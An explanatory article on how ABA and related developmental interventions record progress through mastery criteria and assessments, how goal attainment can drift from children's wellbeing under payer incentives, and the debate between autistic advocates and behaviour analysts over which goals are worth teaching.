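# Optimising recorded goals in developmental intervention: how an AI system can drift from a person's wellbeing

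## How progress is recorded in developmental intervention

Developmental interventions are services that teach skills to people, mostly children, whose development differs from that of their peers. Well-known examples include applied behaviour analysis (ABA), speech therapy and special education. In each, adults set goals for the child, record what the child does, and change the teaching when progress stalls. Software now helps staff choose goals and adjust the teaching. People usually judge that software by goal attainment, which is the number or share of set goals that the records show as met. This measure does not establish whether children who meet more goals also have better lives.

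Practitioners of applied behaviour analysis (ABA) keep extensive records. ABA is a family of teaching and behaviour-change practices based on learning theory and widely used with autistic children, though people often take it for a single treatment. The National Academies (2025), in *The Comprehensive Autism Care Demonstration*, a study of autism care for US military families, found that the Defense Health Agency had often made this mistake in its reports to Congress. A national clearinghouse on autism research lists 28 practices supported by enough evidence, and 20 of them come from ABA. Some ABA practices are small and focused, such as reinforcement, which means following a response with something the child wants so that the response becomes more frequent. Comprehensive programmes combine many such practices. They usually pursue many goals at once and run for nine to twelve months or more,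 at 10 to 20 hours a week or more. Teaching ranges from drills at a table to naturalistic programmes, in which the adult follows the child's interests and teaches during play and daily routines.

### One child's programme

Ines is an imagined three-year-old with an autism diagnosis. She speaks a few words and sweeps everything off the table at nursery when the room gets loud. A behaviour analyst, a clinician with at least a master's degree, observes her, interviews her parents and works through a standard skills assessment. The analyst also does a functional assessment to try to work out what the table-sweeping gets her, which in this example is escape from the noise.

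The analyst then writes a treatment plan. In the United States, the payer is often Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. According to the *State Medicaid & Children’s Health Insurance Program Applied Behavior Analysis Toolkit* (2026), a guide for state officials from the federal agency in charge of Medicaid, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a proper plan contains assessment results, measurable goals with a baseline for each, the weekly hours, the expected length of treatment and a way of monitoring progress. People have long disagreed about which goals are right for an autistic child and who should choose them. One of Ines's goals is to ask for what she needs. That goal is too broad to score, so the analyst divides it into targets, each of which is one specific behaviour or skill that staff teach and record. Handing over a picture card to ask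 for a break is one target, and asking for help with a shoe is another.

A technician usually does the daily teaching. The common US credential requires a high-school education, a 40-hour training course and a competency assessment. CMS suggests one to two hours of supervision for every ten hours of direct treatment. Ines's technician uses discrete trial training, which Sam (2025), in *Discrete Trial Training*, describes as breaking a behaviour into single teaching units, repeating each unit several times and reinforcing correct responses. Sam also warns that people often confuse this method with the whole of ABA.

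In a trial for the break card, the technician puts a hard puzzle in front of Ines and lays the card within reach. If she does nothing, the technician prompts her, perhaps by pointing at the card or guiding her hand to it. When she hands the card over, the technician takes the puzzle away and gives her a minute in a quiet corner as reinforcement. Over the following days the technician fades the prompts, so that Ines has to start the exchange herself.

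After each trial the technician enters the result, often on a tablet: correct without help, correct with a prompt, or incorrect. Eight unprompted requests in ten trials is a score of 80%. The entry does not show whether Ines was tired or close to tears, unless somebody has defined that as a behaviour to count.

The analyst sets a mastery criterion in advance, which is the recorded performance at which a target counts as learned. A common criterion is 80% correct over three sessions, though the level affects how well a skill lasts. The teaching checklist in *Discrete Trial Training (DTT)*, from the National Professional Development Center on Autism Spectrum Disorders, gives 90% over three consecutive sessions as its example. In that checklist, the teacher first checks that the child still has an earlier skill, then presents the new step. If the child gets it right, the teacher repeats it several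 times, records the results, and moves to a harder level only once the child has reached the criterion. If the child gets it wrong, the teacher runs the trial again.

Suppose Ines scores 30%, 60%, 80%, 90% and 80% on five successive days. Under the 80% rule, she masters the target on the fifth day, and the technician starts the next one. If her scores had stayed at 30%, the analyst would have tried a different prompt, a more attractive reward or a smaller step.

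Every few months the analyst summarises these records in a report for the payer, with graphs, a count of mastered targets, new assessment results and a request for more hours. Washington State authorises treatment for three to six months at a time. Georgia requires assessment results no more than two months old when the new period begins, and asks for objective data as well as the clinician's account.

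Speech therapy and special education run on a similar cycle. A speech therapist working on the "s" sound might ask for clear production in 80% of single words, tally the attempts, and move on to whole sentences when the child reaches that level. In American schools, a pupil with a disability has an individualised education programme, a legal plan that includes measurable annual goals and a statement of how the school will measure progress towards them. An objective from such a plan can look much the same on paper as an ABA target once it is restated for discrete trials. In a training module from the National Professional Development Center on Autism Spectrum Disorders, the objective that a pupil give two objects to an adult is considered too loose for these trials, so the teacher has to restate it with an antecedent (what happens just before), a behaviour and a criterion for mastery.

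### What the standard assessments record

Trial data come from the people who do the teaching. Clinicians also use published assessments, which are less tied to any one programme, and three of these are very common.

The Verbal Behavior Milestones Assessment and Placement Program (VB-MAPP) is an inventory of early language and learning skills, set against the milestones of typical development from birth to 48 months. The assessor tests or observes whether the child has each skill. Clinicians use the results to choose goals and later use the same inventory to check progress, so a programme can score well by teaching the specific skills it tests.

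The Vineland Adaptive Behavior Scales, now in their third edition, measure what a person usually does in everyday life. A parent or another adult who knows the child well reports on communication, daily living skills such as dressing and eating, and socialisation, with optional sections on motor skills and problem behaviour. Scores show how the child compares with others of the same age. Because the questions concern habits at home and elsewhere, the Vineland can show whether the child uses a skill outside the therapy room.

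The Social Responsiveness Scale (SRS-2) is a questionnaire on which a parent or teacher rates how often a child shows social difficulties and repetitive behaviours. A higher score means more visible autistic features. *Advances in supporting development in autistic children and youth* (Penner, Zwaigenbaum and colleagues, 2026) lists the SRS among measures of autism features and the Vineland among measures of adaptive behaviour in its review of longitudinal research. The difference matters when someone offers a score as proof of benefit, because a child's SRS-2 score can fall when social life becomes easier for her, but also when she learns to mask (hide autistic traits to fit in).

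CMS advises states to require at least one standardised outcome instrument and not to accept measures written by providers. It names five instruments, including the VB-MAPP, all of which are inventories of skills.

### From a recorded response to a good life

Ines's parents want the programme to help her life go well. Wellbeing here means how a person's life goes for them, including how they feel, what they can do and what they value. A technician's entry is connected to Ines's wellbeing only through a chain of four links.

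| Link | For Ines | Who can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded response | She hands over the card, unprompted, on the seventh trial | The technician |
| Mastered target | She scores 80% or better in three sessions | Anyone who reads the data |
| Skill used in daily life | She asks for a break at nursery when the noise rises | Nursery staff and parents |
| Wellbeing | Her days there distress her less, and she has more say in them | Ines, in words or conduct, and people who know her well |

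Any link in this chain can fail. A technician may lean towards the card without noticing and score the response as unprompted. Ines may master the target in a quiet clinic but never use the card at nursery. This is a failure of generalisation, which means using a learned skill with people, places or materials other than those used in teaching. When ABA's founders Donald Baer, Montrose Wolf and Todd Risley set out the field's seven defining features in 1968, they included generality, the requirement that effects last and appear in other settings. Wolf later added social validity, which means that the people affected judge the goals, procedures and results to be worthwhile and acceptable.

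The link between using a skill and being better off is the hardest to check. Ines may use the card perfectly at nursery, but the staff may be too busy to honour it. She may also find the drills so unpleasant that this outweighs the benefit of the card. CMS concedes that "observable external actions do not consider internal emotional or cognitive states", and lists this among the caveats to ABA's founding principles. Some of what makes a life good also lies outside the child's repertoire. Penner and colleagues report that autistic people give a prominent place to acceptance and meaningful inclusion, which depend largely on how other people behave.

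The taught skills can still be real. A review commissioned by the National Academies covered six meta-analyses of comprehensive ABA programmes for young children, with 73 studies and 2,241 children in total. The comparison groups mostly received the usual local services or a mixture of methods. Gains in IQ and adaptive behaviour were positive and mostly moderate to large, more clearly so for IQ. This is decent evidence that the programmes improve children's abilities, but it doesn't show that they improve wellbeing, since a child can score higher on both measures and be no happier.

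A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the thing that matters. Goal attainment is a proxy for wellbeing. It is the second link in the chain, and two more connections must hold for it to reflect wellbeing. A proxy may be a poor one from the start because somebody chose it badly. Proxy drift, by contrast, is a growing gap between a proxy and what it stands for, caused by decisions made to raise the proxy.

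Suppose Ines's analyst, under pressure to show progress, splits the break request into two targets, one for puzzles and one for drawing. Ines now masters two targets instead of one, but her day at nursery is unchanged. Nobody has falsified anything, and each target is defensible on its own. If the analyst does the same for every child on the caseload, the clinic's attainment figures rise without any change in the children's lives. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it the goal.

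### Why payers look at the record

The pressure on Ines's analyst is realistic, because the clinic's income depends on the record. Most state Medicaid programmes that pay clinics directly do so in units of 15 minutes. In 2025 the rate for a technician's unit ran from $10.39 in North Dakota to $22.63 in Alaska. A clinic therefore earns more by billing more hours, and it can keep billing only if the payer renews the authorisation. CMS advises states to base renewal on measurable indicators, which it names as goal mastery, behaviour reduction, generalisation of skills and caregiver engagement. It also lists warning signs of erroneous or improper billing, including long hours without documented improvement and reassessments that show no progress.

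A clinic with flat graphs thus has reason to worry, whatever the cause. Federal law reduces the risk somewhat by entitling children under 21 on Medicaid to medically necessary care, so a state may not cut off treatment automatically and must decide case by case.

Officials are raising this now because spending has grown. Medicaid and the linked Children's Health Insurance Program paid about $1.94 billion for ABA in 2021 and $10.1 billion in 2025, a rise of 421%. Becker's Behavioral Health, citing a New York Times investigation, reports in *CMS unveils autism care toolkit after 421% spending increase* that Colorado's Medicaid program spent more in a year on autism therapy for children than on emergency room care for all patients. Audits and reviews in seven states have found at least $198.4 million in improper payments for autism services.

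In its press release announcing the toolkit on 4 August, CMS (2026) compared the 421% rise in ABA spending with a 67% rise in the number of children with an autism diagnosis "receiving services". According to the toolkit, the 67% is the growth in the number of autistic people who received any Medicaid service, from 1.15 million to 1.92 million. The number of autistic children who received ABA rose by 189%. The 421% also includes ABA for people without an autism diagnosis, many of them children with attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. ABA spending on people without an autism diagnosis rose from $77.6 million to $1.47 billion. Excluding them, ABA spending rose by roughly 360%, or about 60% per child treated, which is still steep but far less than the press release suggests. Average weekly hours grew by 22% over the same years, to 17.33, so longer treatment weeks account for only part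 of the increase per child.

CMS proposes looking less at hours and more at results. It writes that 40 hours a week "is not a best practice", partly because a small child needs time to eat, nap and use the toilet. It also states that more hours are not associated with better outcomes. Its own evidence does not support so firm a claim, because two of the four meta-analyses it summarises on the point found greater gains with more hours, and the other two found no difference. The toolkit creates no new federal requirements, but it encourages states to demand updated assessments and progress data at each renewal, and to consider value-based payment, under which part of a provider's income depends on measured performance.

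How much value-based payment helps depends on what counts as a result. CMS mentions generalisation, caregiver satisfaction and emergency department visits as things to measure, and its checklist for states includes a question about emphasising mental health and self-advocacy over "normalization". But its advice on reviews during treatment gives goal mastery and behaviour reduction as examples of "functionally meaningful progress", which treats these measures as if they were improvements in a child's daily life. A clinic can produce mastered targets faster than it can produce those improvements, and can count them much more easily. CMS recognises that providers paid by results might avoid children with greater support needs, and it recommends adjusting payments for risk. That adjustment protects access to treatment but doesn't stop clinics from choosing easy targets for children already in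 the programme. If payment were tied to goal mastery, software that raised the count of mastered targets would also raise the clinic's income.

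## Choosing goals and deciding who chooses them

Software that adjusts Ines's teaching works on whatever targets people give it. Suppose one target is for her to look an adult in the eye when told to. Better software would teach her this in fewer sessions, and the graph of her progress would look much like the graph for the break card. The analyst could not tell from the trial data that the target was a bad choice. People have to judge before the teaching starts whether a goal is worth having, and in autism services they have disagreed about this for decades.

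### Lovaas and the aim of being indistinguishable

Much of the disagreement goes back to a 1987 study by Ivar Lovaas, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles. Nineteen young autistic children received intensive one-to-one behavioural therapy for two years or more, and forty others received much less of it or none. Lovaas assigned children to the intensive group if the project had enough therapists, rather than at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. According to Schuck, Tagavi and colleagues (2021), in *Neurodiversity and Autism Intervention*, 47% of the intensive group reached an IQ in the normal range and a place in a mainstream classroom, compared with 2% of the others.

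The therapy averaged 40 hours a week, though Leaf, Cihon and colleagues (2021) point out in *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention*, a reply to ABA's critics, that some children received far less. Two of these authors worked with Lovaas for years. They confirm that therapists on the project spanked children in the early 1970s and that Lovaas had used electric shock in the 1960s, by their account only against life-threatening self-injury.

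Lovaas described the children who did best as indistinguishable from their peers, and some practitioners made this the aim of treatment. Nicolosi and Dillenburger (2025), in *Neurodiversity*, argue that the phrase meant only that the children had gained the life skills of others their age, so that they could make friends and go to school unaided. This milder reading is fair for part of what Lovaas measured, since a child who can follow lessons in an ordinary classroom has gained a useful skill. But "indistinguishable" describes how a child looks to other people. If the aim is for a child to make friends and go to school unaided, a clinician can write those down as goals and check them without asking whether the child still seems autistic.

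Leaf and colleagues also argue that the outcome measures in this research were standardised and objective, which makes it hard to claim that the children were merely masking. This argument works for IQ, because a child can't pretend to solve a puzzle. It is much weaker for school placement and the behaviours that clinicians use in diagnosis, because an observer would record the same thing for a child who is at ease and one who works all day to seem at ease.

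### Wolf's three questions and who got to answer them

The idea of social validity already gave behaviour analysts a way to raise this problem. In 1978 Wolf proposed that they ask the people affected about three things. *The Social Validity of Behavioral Interventions* (Baiden, Williams and colleagues, 2024) summarises these as the significance of the goals, the appropriateness of the procedures and the importance of the effects.

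Wolf was inconsistent about who those people are. He wrote variously of participants, consumers and society, as Mathur, Tarbox and colleagues (2026) note in *Listening with Humility*, a dialogue between two behaviour analysts and two of the field's critics. A mother, a teacher and a child can all be consumers of the same programme and may well disagree about whether the child should stop flapping her hands.

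In practice, researchers mostly asked the adults around the child. Baiden and colleagues cite several reviews which found that researchers studying behavioural intervention seldom assess social validity. Those who do rarely ask about the goals or ask the disabled participants anything. Parents usually get the questionnaire from the same team that treats their child, which makes it awkward to complain.

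Leaf and colleagues agree that autistic people seldom help to choose the goals in published research, and are worried that reporting hasn't improved over the years. They are less sure about ordinary clinics, which have no system for reporting such data, and suggest that whether a clinic keeps its clients may be one sign of social validity. This is a weak sign because parents decide whether to stay, and Nicolosi and Dillenburger report that families of profoundly autistic people often struggle to find a good provider.

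### The case against rewarding "passing"

Ari Ne'eman is an autistic scholar of disability policy who co-founded the Autistic Self Advocacy Network, an American organisation run by autistic people. In *When Disability Is Defined by Behavior, Outcome Measures Should Not Promote “Passing”*, Ne'eman (2021) starts from the fact that clinicians diagnose autism by behaviour. People may therefore judge a treatment by whether it reduces the number of autistic behaviours. A lower count is not necessarily an improvement, because the count mixes traits that hurt the person with traits that only look unusual.

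Ne'eman's main example is a rating scale for repetitive behaviour that researchers adapted from one for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Clinical trials have used it as their main outcome. Its list includes hand flapping, lining up objects, rereading the same book and drawing things the child is especially interested in. People with OCD find their compulsions distressing, but autistic people mostly repeat things because they enjoy it or it calms them. A treatment could therefore improve a child's score by taking away something she likes.

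"Passing" means hiding a stigmatised trait by acting like the majority. For autistic people it largely overlaps with masking, which studies link to poorer mental health. Ne'eman argues that because passing is a burden, clinicians should by default leave autistic traits alone. At present, critics have to show that a trait is harmless before anyone agrees to stop working on it. Ne'eman would instead require clinicians to show that suppressing the trait is necessary to prevent harm, and that nothing less burdensome for the autistic person would prevent it.

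Self-injury easily qualifies as an exception. Manuel Casanova, a critic of neurodiversity, objected that head-banging and eye-gouging are not a blessing. Ne'eman replies that neurodiversity advocates never asked anyone to leave such behaviour untreated, and that they generally support teaching useful skills. A parent's wish for a child who looks normal does not qualify. Harm to other people can qualify, but Ne'eman wants professionals to check that the harm is real. An autistic person may choose to pass as non-autistic in a particular situation, for example to avoid prejudice, and Ne'eman accepts this as long as nobody uses passing as an outcome measure.

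The hard part of this position is deciding what counts as harm. Hand flapping injures nobody, but a child may be bullied for it, and the bullying is harmful. Under Ne'eman's test, the next question is whether there is a less onerous remedy. Usually there is, because the school can deal with the bullies, but schools sometimes fail to do this and the child suffers. Ne'eman would leave the choice to the autistic person, which is sensible for a teenager but doesn't help much with Ines, who is three.

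### What autistic adults think of common goals

Researchers have recently begun to ask autistic adults directly about goals. Chazin, Ledford and colleagues (2024), in *Centering Autistic Perspectives*, surveyed 660 people online about the goals, settings and procedures common in work with young autistic children. Of these, 226 were autistic, and the rest were mainly caregivers and early childhood practitioners. Respondents approved of goals that promote self-determination and disapproved of goals that promote masking. They named the child as the most important party in decisions about the child's education.

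Mathur and colleagues report that the overwhelming majority of the autistic adults rated increasing eye contact and decreasing stereotypy (repetitive movements or sounds, which many autistic people call stimming) as very low priorities or as goals that should never be taught. The adults strongly approved of teaching communication and self-advocacy, including how to say "stop" or "no". They disliked arbitrary rewards such as sweets and tokens.

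Baiden and colleagues asked 235 autistic adults similar questions, also online, and published a figure for each goal. The percentages below are the share of respondents who agreed at least slightly that a goal was good.

| Goal | Autistic adults who endorsed it |
|---|---|
| Reducing danger | 96.2% |
| Improving communication skills | 91.5% |
| Reducing self-injury | 90.9% |
| Increasing independence | 88.3% |
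| Using the toilet | 87.9% |
| Learning the rules of interaction | 68.8% |
| Improving school readiness | 49.1% |
| Improving sensory tolerance | 36.7% |
| Reducing noncompliance | 26.8% |
| Increasing eye contact | 20.1% |
| Reducing repetitive movements | 11.9% |

The pattern is close to the distinction Ne'eman draws. About nine in ten of these adults wanted to reduce self-injury, so they did not object to reducing a behaviour as such. The wording of a goal also seems to matter a good deal. "Reducing noncompliance" had 27% support and "reducing danger" had 96%, yet teaching a child to stop at the kerb when an adult shouts could fall under either.

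These numbers may not reflect the wishes of autistic children. Only people who could find and complete an online questionnaire took part, which leaves out young children and probably most adults with a severe intellectual disability. In the sample that Baiden and colleagues recruited, the average age at diagnosis was about 25, and only 30% said they had received behavioural intervention as children, so most were never in Ines's position. The researchers couldn't establish whether people who had received it answered differently from those who hadn't. Mathur and colleagues raise a related problem with the survey by Chazin and colleagues. Some of its goals matter mostly to children who also have an intellectual disability, and it is hard to know what autistic adults without one had in mind when they rated those goals.

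A fifth of the adults in the survey by Baiden and colleagues thought eye contact was a good goal. A result like this can shift the burden of proof for a goal, but it doesn't show what a particular child would want.

### What parents want

Parents and professionals agree with autistic adults more than the public dispute suggests. *Community perspectives on the appropriateness and importance of support goals* (2023), a survey in New Zealand and Australia by Hannah Waddington and colleagues, found that all these groups agreed on the highest-priority goals for young autistic children. Autistic adults were more cautious than the other groups about early support in general.

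Jordan, Waddington and colleagues (2026), in *Priorities and Perspectives Regarding Goals and Outcomes of Support for Autistic Children*, reviewed 15 studies of what people want for autistic children up to age 12. Twelve studies included parents and eight included autistic adults. Communication and the child's mental wellbeing were the most common high priorities, and reducing autistic traits was the most common low one. Studies from before 2020 dealt more with skills and behaviour, and later ones more with autonomy and wellbeing. Some of that change may come from the questions researchers chose to ask, so it isn't clear how far people have changed their minds.

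Parents' views varied more than those of the other groups. Some put spoken language first, citing safety and taking part in the community. A parent can want speech so that a lost child could tell a stranger her name, without wanting the child to look normal. Of the autistic adults Baiden and colleagues surveyed, 99% wanted staff to promote any method of communication that works, and only 13% wanted them to focus mainly on speech. Ines's parents can take both views seriously by having her learn words while she keeps the picture card.

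### The replies from behaviour analysts

The behaviour analysts Travers and Tincani (2025) respond to critics in *In Defense of Applied Behavior Analysis and Evidence-Based Practice*, arguing that the shared opinions of neurodiversity advocates cannot represent everyone on the autism spectrum. Nicolosi and Dillenburger, also behaviour analysts, add that Judy Singer, the sociologist usually credited with the idea of neurodiversity, said her original thesis was only about people with average or high intelligence. Profoundly autistic people often have an intellectual disability and may seriously injure themselves. According to Nicolosi and Dillenburger, they tend not to learn skills without explicit teaching. The children with the greatest needs could therefore lose the most if criticism from articulate adults makes clinicians reluctant to teach.

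The objection is correct about who has been heard. Mathur and colleagues call the absence of nonspeaking and minimally speaking people perhaps the largest limitation of their own dialogue. But the defenders of ABA haven't shown what those people want either, so it doesn't follow that they would want the goals that the critics reject. Roughly nine in ten of the surveyed autistic adults also endorsed the skills that the defenders have most in mind, such as communicating, using the toilet and not hurting oneself. Nicolosi and Dillenburger say that some activists see any attempt to teach a new behaviour as rejecting the person. Some may, but Ne'eman does not, and Schuck and colleagues report that many advocates favour respectful intervention that teaches useful skills and improves a person's life in that person's own view.

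Leaf and colleagues would like society to be more accepting, but they think that until it is, behaviour analysts have an obligation to prepare autistic clients for the society that exists. They cite research in which observers judged people more negatively for repetitive movements, and a review which found that reducing these movements generally went along with desirable changes in other behaviour, such as play. They say they want clients to be able to choose whether to adapt to a situation.

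Prejudice harms the child whether or not it is fair, so this concern should be taken seriously. However, the aim of giving the child a choice is hard to reconcile with how clinics record targets. If a clinician wants Ines to be able to keep her hands still when it suits her, Ines should decide when that is. A target such as "fewer than two instances of hand flapping per session" doesn't let her decide, because she can meet it only by keeping her hands still whenever the technician is counting.

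Leaf and colleagues also observe that none of the reviews of treatments for stereotypy indicated harm or abuse. This is weak reassurance because, as Schuck and colleagues note, researchers who study non-drug autism interventions seldom consider adverse events. Leaf and colleagues call for more research on the question.

Travers and Tincani argue that every claim about ABA should meet the same standard of evidence, whoever makes it. Social validity, they write, does not mean accepting the views of any self-identified group without conditions. They are surely right about factual claims, such as the claim that a procedure causes trauma. But whether eye contact is worth a three-year-old's time is partly a question of value, and we can't answer it by experiment without some view of what is good for her. The same standard applies to clinics, so a clinic that proposes to teach eye contact should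 have evidence that it will help this child with something she needs.

Travers and Tincani also point out that some neurodiversity organisations defend facilitated communication, in which a helper supports a disabled person's hand or arm while the person points to letters. Dozens of controlled studies have shown that the helper writes the messages. Travers and Tincani use this to cast doubt on what the same organisations say about ABA, which is a poor inference, since being wrong about facilitated communication doesn't make them wrong about ABA. But the finding matters for anyone who wants to give nonspeaking people a say, because a preference obtained through a helper may not be the child's own, and nobody should enter it in her record as if it were.

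### Reform from inside the field

Some behaviour analysts have taken up the criticism. Mathur and colleagues describe a 2024 article in which Allen and colleagues draw on disability studies to propose that practitioners pay more attention to clients' identity, dignity and self-determination, and judge social validity from the client's standpoint. Travers and Tincani name the same article among those whose ideas, they fear, will lead practitioners to avoid effective teaching.

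The critics in the 2026 dialogue, Nick Chown and Elsa Suckle, work in critical autism studies, an academic field led by autistic people that studies how society shapes autistic lives. They think ABA's basic principles apply to behaviour in general, and they don't call for ABA to end. They object to applying those principles without understanding autism. Their example is "quiet hands", a technique for stopping children from moving their hands. A practitioner would record less stimming and report a success. If the movement helped the child calm herself or concentrate, the practitioner would have no record of that loss. Chown and Suckle also warn that some providers advertise themselves as "neurodiversity-affirming" without changing anything of substance. A buyer could ask such a provider which goals it has turned down in the past year, and why.

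Reformers have suggested simple rules for choosing goals. These help, but each lets some bad goals through. One is to add skills rather than take behaviours away, which would allow teaching eye contact but rule out reducing self-injury. Another, from the dialogue, is to ask whether staff would work on the same behaviour with a child who isn't autistic. This would stop most work on hand flapping. But it could still allow eye contact goals, because plenty of adults tell non-autistic children to look at them when they are speaking, and it could rule out picture cards, which few adults would teach those children to use. Mathur and colleagues also advise practitioners to consider changing the environment before assuming that the client has to change. This is good advice when a nursery is noisy, but less useful when a child can't tell anyone that she is in pain.

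### A screen for a proposed goal

No single rule is enough, so it makes sense to ask the four questions below about every goal before it enters the programme, and to write down the answers. The questions come from the arguments on both sides.

| Question | What to find out | Reason to reject or rewrite the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Whose problem does it solve? | What goes wrong at present, and for whom | The main benefit is to the comfort of adults or to how the child looks |
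| Would the person choose it? | What she indicates in words or conduct, then the views of people who know her and of autistic adults | Other people want it and she resists it |
| Could the surroundings change instead? | What staff could do differently with rooms, routines or their own behaviour | Such a change would solve the problem at less cost to her |
| What does failure cost? | What she loses if she never learns it, and what she loses if she learns it and it was a mistake | Waiting is cheap and a mistake would be costly |

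These questions need judgement, and adding up the answers would be a mistake. A small child may not want to stop at the kerb, but the consequences of failure are so serious that her parents should have her learn it anyway. A numerical score would also give clinics a reason to word their goals to score well.

Baiden and colleagues found that 95% of autistic adults wanted children who can communicate their needs to take a leading role in setting goals. More than 60% also accepted a leading role for parents, and about as many accepted one for professionals, so most apparently had some kind of shared decision in mind. For Ines, the analyst could draft each goal, and her parents and the nursery staff could answer the questions about it from what they see every day. A paid autistic adviser could then review the result, much as Mathur and colleagues recommend for programme design. If these people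 can't agree and nobody is in danger, the goal can wait, in line with Ne'eman's default.

Ines can contribute more than her few words suggest. Leaf and colleagues mention concurrent chains, a method in which a child tries two or more teaching arrangements, each paired with a signal such as a coloured card, and then picks a signal to choose which arrangement comes next. Her choices would show which kind of teaching she prefers, but not whether she wants the skill being taught. Her parents and the analyst would still have to infer that from how she behaves when she can use the skill freely. Her refusal in the middle of a session should be able to stop the teaching, whatever the result of the screen.

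Software can weaken this process if it proposes goals straight from an assessment. A program that suggests every VB-MAPP skill Ines lacks would produce a long list of goals that nobody has given a reason for. Leaf and colleagues, who defend ABA on most points, say that an analyst should not pick a goal solely because it will tick a box on a standardised assessment. A safer design lets the program choose only among goals that have already passed the screen.

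**Asking for a break.** Ines's table-sweeping is a problem for the nursery staff, but also for her, because she has no other way to get away from the noise. She can't say whether she would choose this goal, but she already goes to some trouble to get the break that the card would give her. Autistic adults rate communication and the ability to say "stop" very highly. The staff should also work on making the nursery quieter, but it won't be quiet every day, and nobody else can tell exactly when she has had enough. If she never learns to ask, she will go on sweeping tables or put up with the noise, whereas if the goal turns out to be unnecessary, she will have lost a few hours to the teaching. The goal passes, provided that the adults at nursery agree to honour the card.

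*Improving social validity of behavioral interventions implemented with young children* (Chazin, 2022) provides some direct evidence on this kind of teaching. Chazin adapted functional communication training, which teaches a child to ask for what she has been getting through difficult behaviour, to make it less restrictive. All three preschoolers, two of them autistic, communicated more and showed less challenging behaviour. Chazin then adapted schedule thinning, in which adults gradually make the child wait longer for what she asks for, and two of the three learned to tolerate more delay. The measures of social validity were inconclusive. Three children are very few, but the study illustrates how a goal can change during teaching. When "asks for a break" becomes "waits for a break", the goal mainly solves a problem for the staff, so it should go through the screen again as a new goal.

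**Eye contact on request.** The target is for Ines to look at an adult's eyes within three seconds of being told to. This mostly helps the adult, who wants to know whether she is listening. It may also help Ines, since *How do adults and teens with self-declared Autism Spectrum Disorder experience eye contact?* (Trevisan, Roberts and colleagues, 2017) notes that difficulties with eye contact can create significant social and occupational barriers. But it is doubtful that she would choose this goal. Only a fifth of the adults in the survey by Baiden and colleagues thought it a good one, and *Deliberate and Self-Conscious Adaptation of Eye-Contact by Autistic Adults* (Garvey, Ryan and Murphy, 2024) describes eye contact as potentially aversive and as something that autistic adults feel social pressure to make. Ines's own response when an adult tries to catch her eye is better evidence, and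 if she turns away every time, that should count heavily against the goal.

The surroundings can change quite easily in this case. An adult can say Ines's name, crouch beside her and accept a nod, a pause or a reach for the toy as a sign that she has heard. Ne'eman points out that autistic people often signal attention in other ways, and that having to look at a face may take up effort they need for the conversation. If Ines never learns to make eye contact on request, some people will misread her, and that could hurt her chances in a job interview. But she can learn it at fifteen if she wants to, whereas teaching it now, if that is a mistake, could make talking to adults unpleasant for her for years.

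The goal therefore fails as written, but the analyst can replace it with one that keeps its useful part, such as "shows in any way that she has heard her name". This is a little harder to score, because the technician has to recognise Ines's signals. The original wording could still be acceptable for someone else, such as a seventeen-year-old who asks for help with eye contact before an interview. That person has chosen the goal, knows what it is for and can drop it afterwards.

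## Turning a goal into a recorded measure

Ines's break card has passed the screen, so her analyst now has to decide what will count as success. The goal "asks for a break when she needs one" could be measured by eight correct exchanges out of ten with the technician, less table-sweeping at nursery, or a better score on a questionnaire her mother fills in twice a year. Ines could succeed on one of these measures and fail on another.

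### The parts of a mastery criterion

To set a mastery criterion such as "80% correct over three sessions", the analyst has to choose the percentage, the number of trials per session, the number of sessions, and whether the sessions must be consecutive. Each choice affects how easily a child can pass by luck.

Suppose Ines has stopped improving and has a 60% chance of getting each trial right. The table gives the probability that she will still reach the criterion within 20 sessions.

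| Criterion | Chance of reaching it by luck |
|---|---|
| 80% of ten trials, in three sessions in a row | 7% |
| 80% of ten trials, in any three sessions | 67% |
| 80% of five trials, in three sessions in a row | 40% |
| 90% of ten trials, in three sessions in a row | 0.2% |

The first two rules look almost the same in a treatment plan. Under the second, Ines will probably "master" a skill that she gets right six times in ten. Shorter sessions also make passing easier, because she is more likely to get four out of five by luck than eight out of ten. Real children have good and bad days, so lucky scores are more common than this calculation suggests.

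A strict criterion also has a drawback. If Ines really can use the card nine times in ten, she has an 80% chance of meeting the 80% rule in her first three sessions, but only a 40% chance of meeting the 90% rule. If she missed the 90% rule, the technician would keep drilling her on something she can already do. The extra practice may be worthwhile for stopping at the kerb, but probably not for naming colours.

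The level also seems to affect how long a skill lasts. Fuller and Fienup (2018), in *A Preliminary Analysis of Mastery Criterion Level*, compared criteria of 50%, 80% and 90%, and found that skills lasted best after the 90% criterion. Their experiment was small, so it doesn't establish the right level for every skill. Researchers could learn more by testing children again later, but McDougale and colleagues (2020) reviewed published teaching studies in *Mastery Criteria and Maintenance* and found that researchers rarely do this. A clinic can do it with little extra work. Ines's technician could offer the card again after a month without practice, and if Ines no longer uses it, the analyst could take the target off the mastered list.

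When staff teach several items together, the analyst must also decide whether the criterion applies to the whole set or to each item. Suppose Ines is learning four picture cards, with five trials for each. She gets three right every time and the fourth, which might be the card for "toilet", right once. That is 16 out of 20, or 80%. If the criterion is 80% across the set, she passes even though she hasn't learned the fourth card.

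Only unprompted responses count towards Ines's score, but a card within reach is a reminder, and so is a technician's glance at it. The analyst should write down which reminders staff may leave in place, because Ines may have none of them in a noisy nursery.

Finally, someone has to record the result, usually the person who did the teaching. As a common safeguard, a second observer scores some sessions independently, and the analyst reports how often the two agreed. This figure can be misleading when a child is doing well, because two observers who each marked 90% of trials correct at random would still agree on 82% of them. It is better to look separately at how often they agree on the incorrect trials.

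### Goal attainment scaling

A mastery criterion has only two outcomes, so it can't show that a child partly reached a goal. In 1968, Thomas Kiresuk and Robert Sherman introduced an alternative, goal attainment scaling, to evaluate community mental health programmes. Before treatment starts, the team describes five possible results for each goal and numbers them from -2 to +2, with 0 as the result they realistically expect. For the break card, the scale might look like this:

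| Score | Result after three months |
|---|---|
| -2 | Sweeps the table and never uses the card |
| -1 | Uses the card when an adult holds it out |
| 0 | Uses the card without help in about half of the noisy periods at nursery |
| +1 | Uses it without help in most noisy periods |
| +2 | Uses it in nearly all of them, with any member of staff |

The team can combine several goals into one score. If all goals have equal weight, the formula is 50 + 10S / √(0.7n + 0.3n²), where S is the sum of the individual goal scores and n is the number of goals. The 0.3 is an assumed correlation between one person's goal scores. A child who does exactly as well as the team expected on every goal gets 50.

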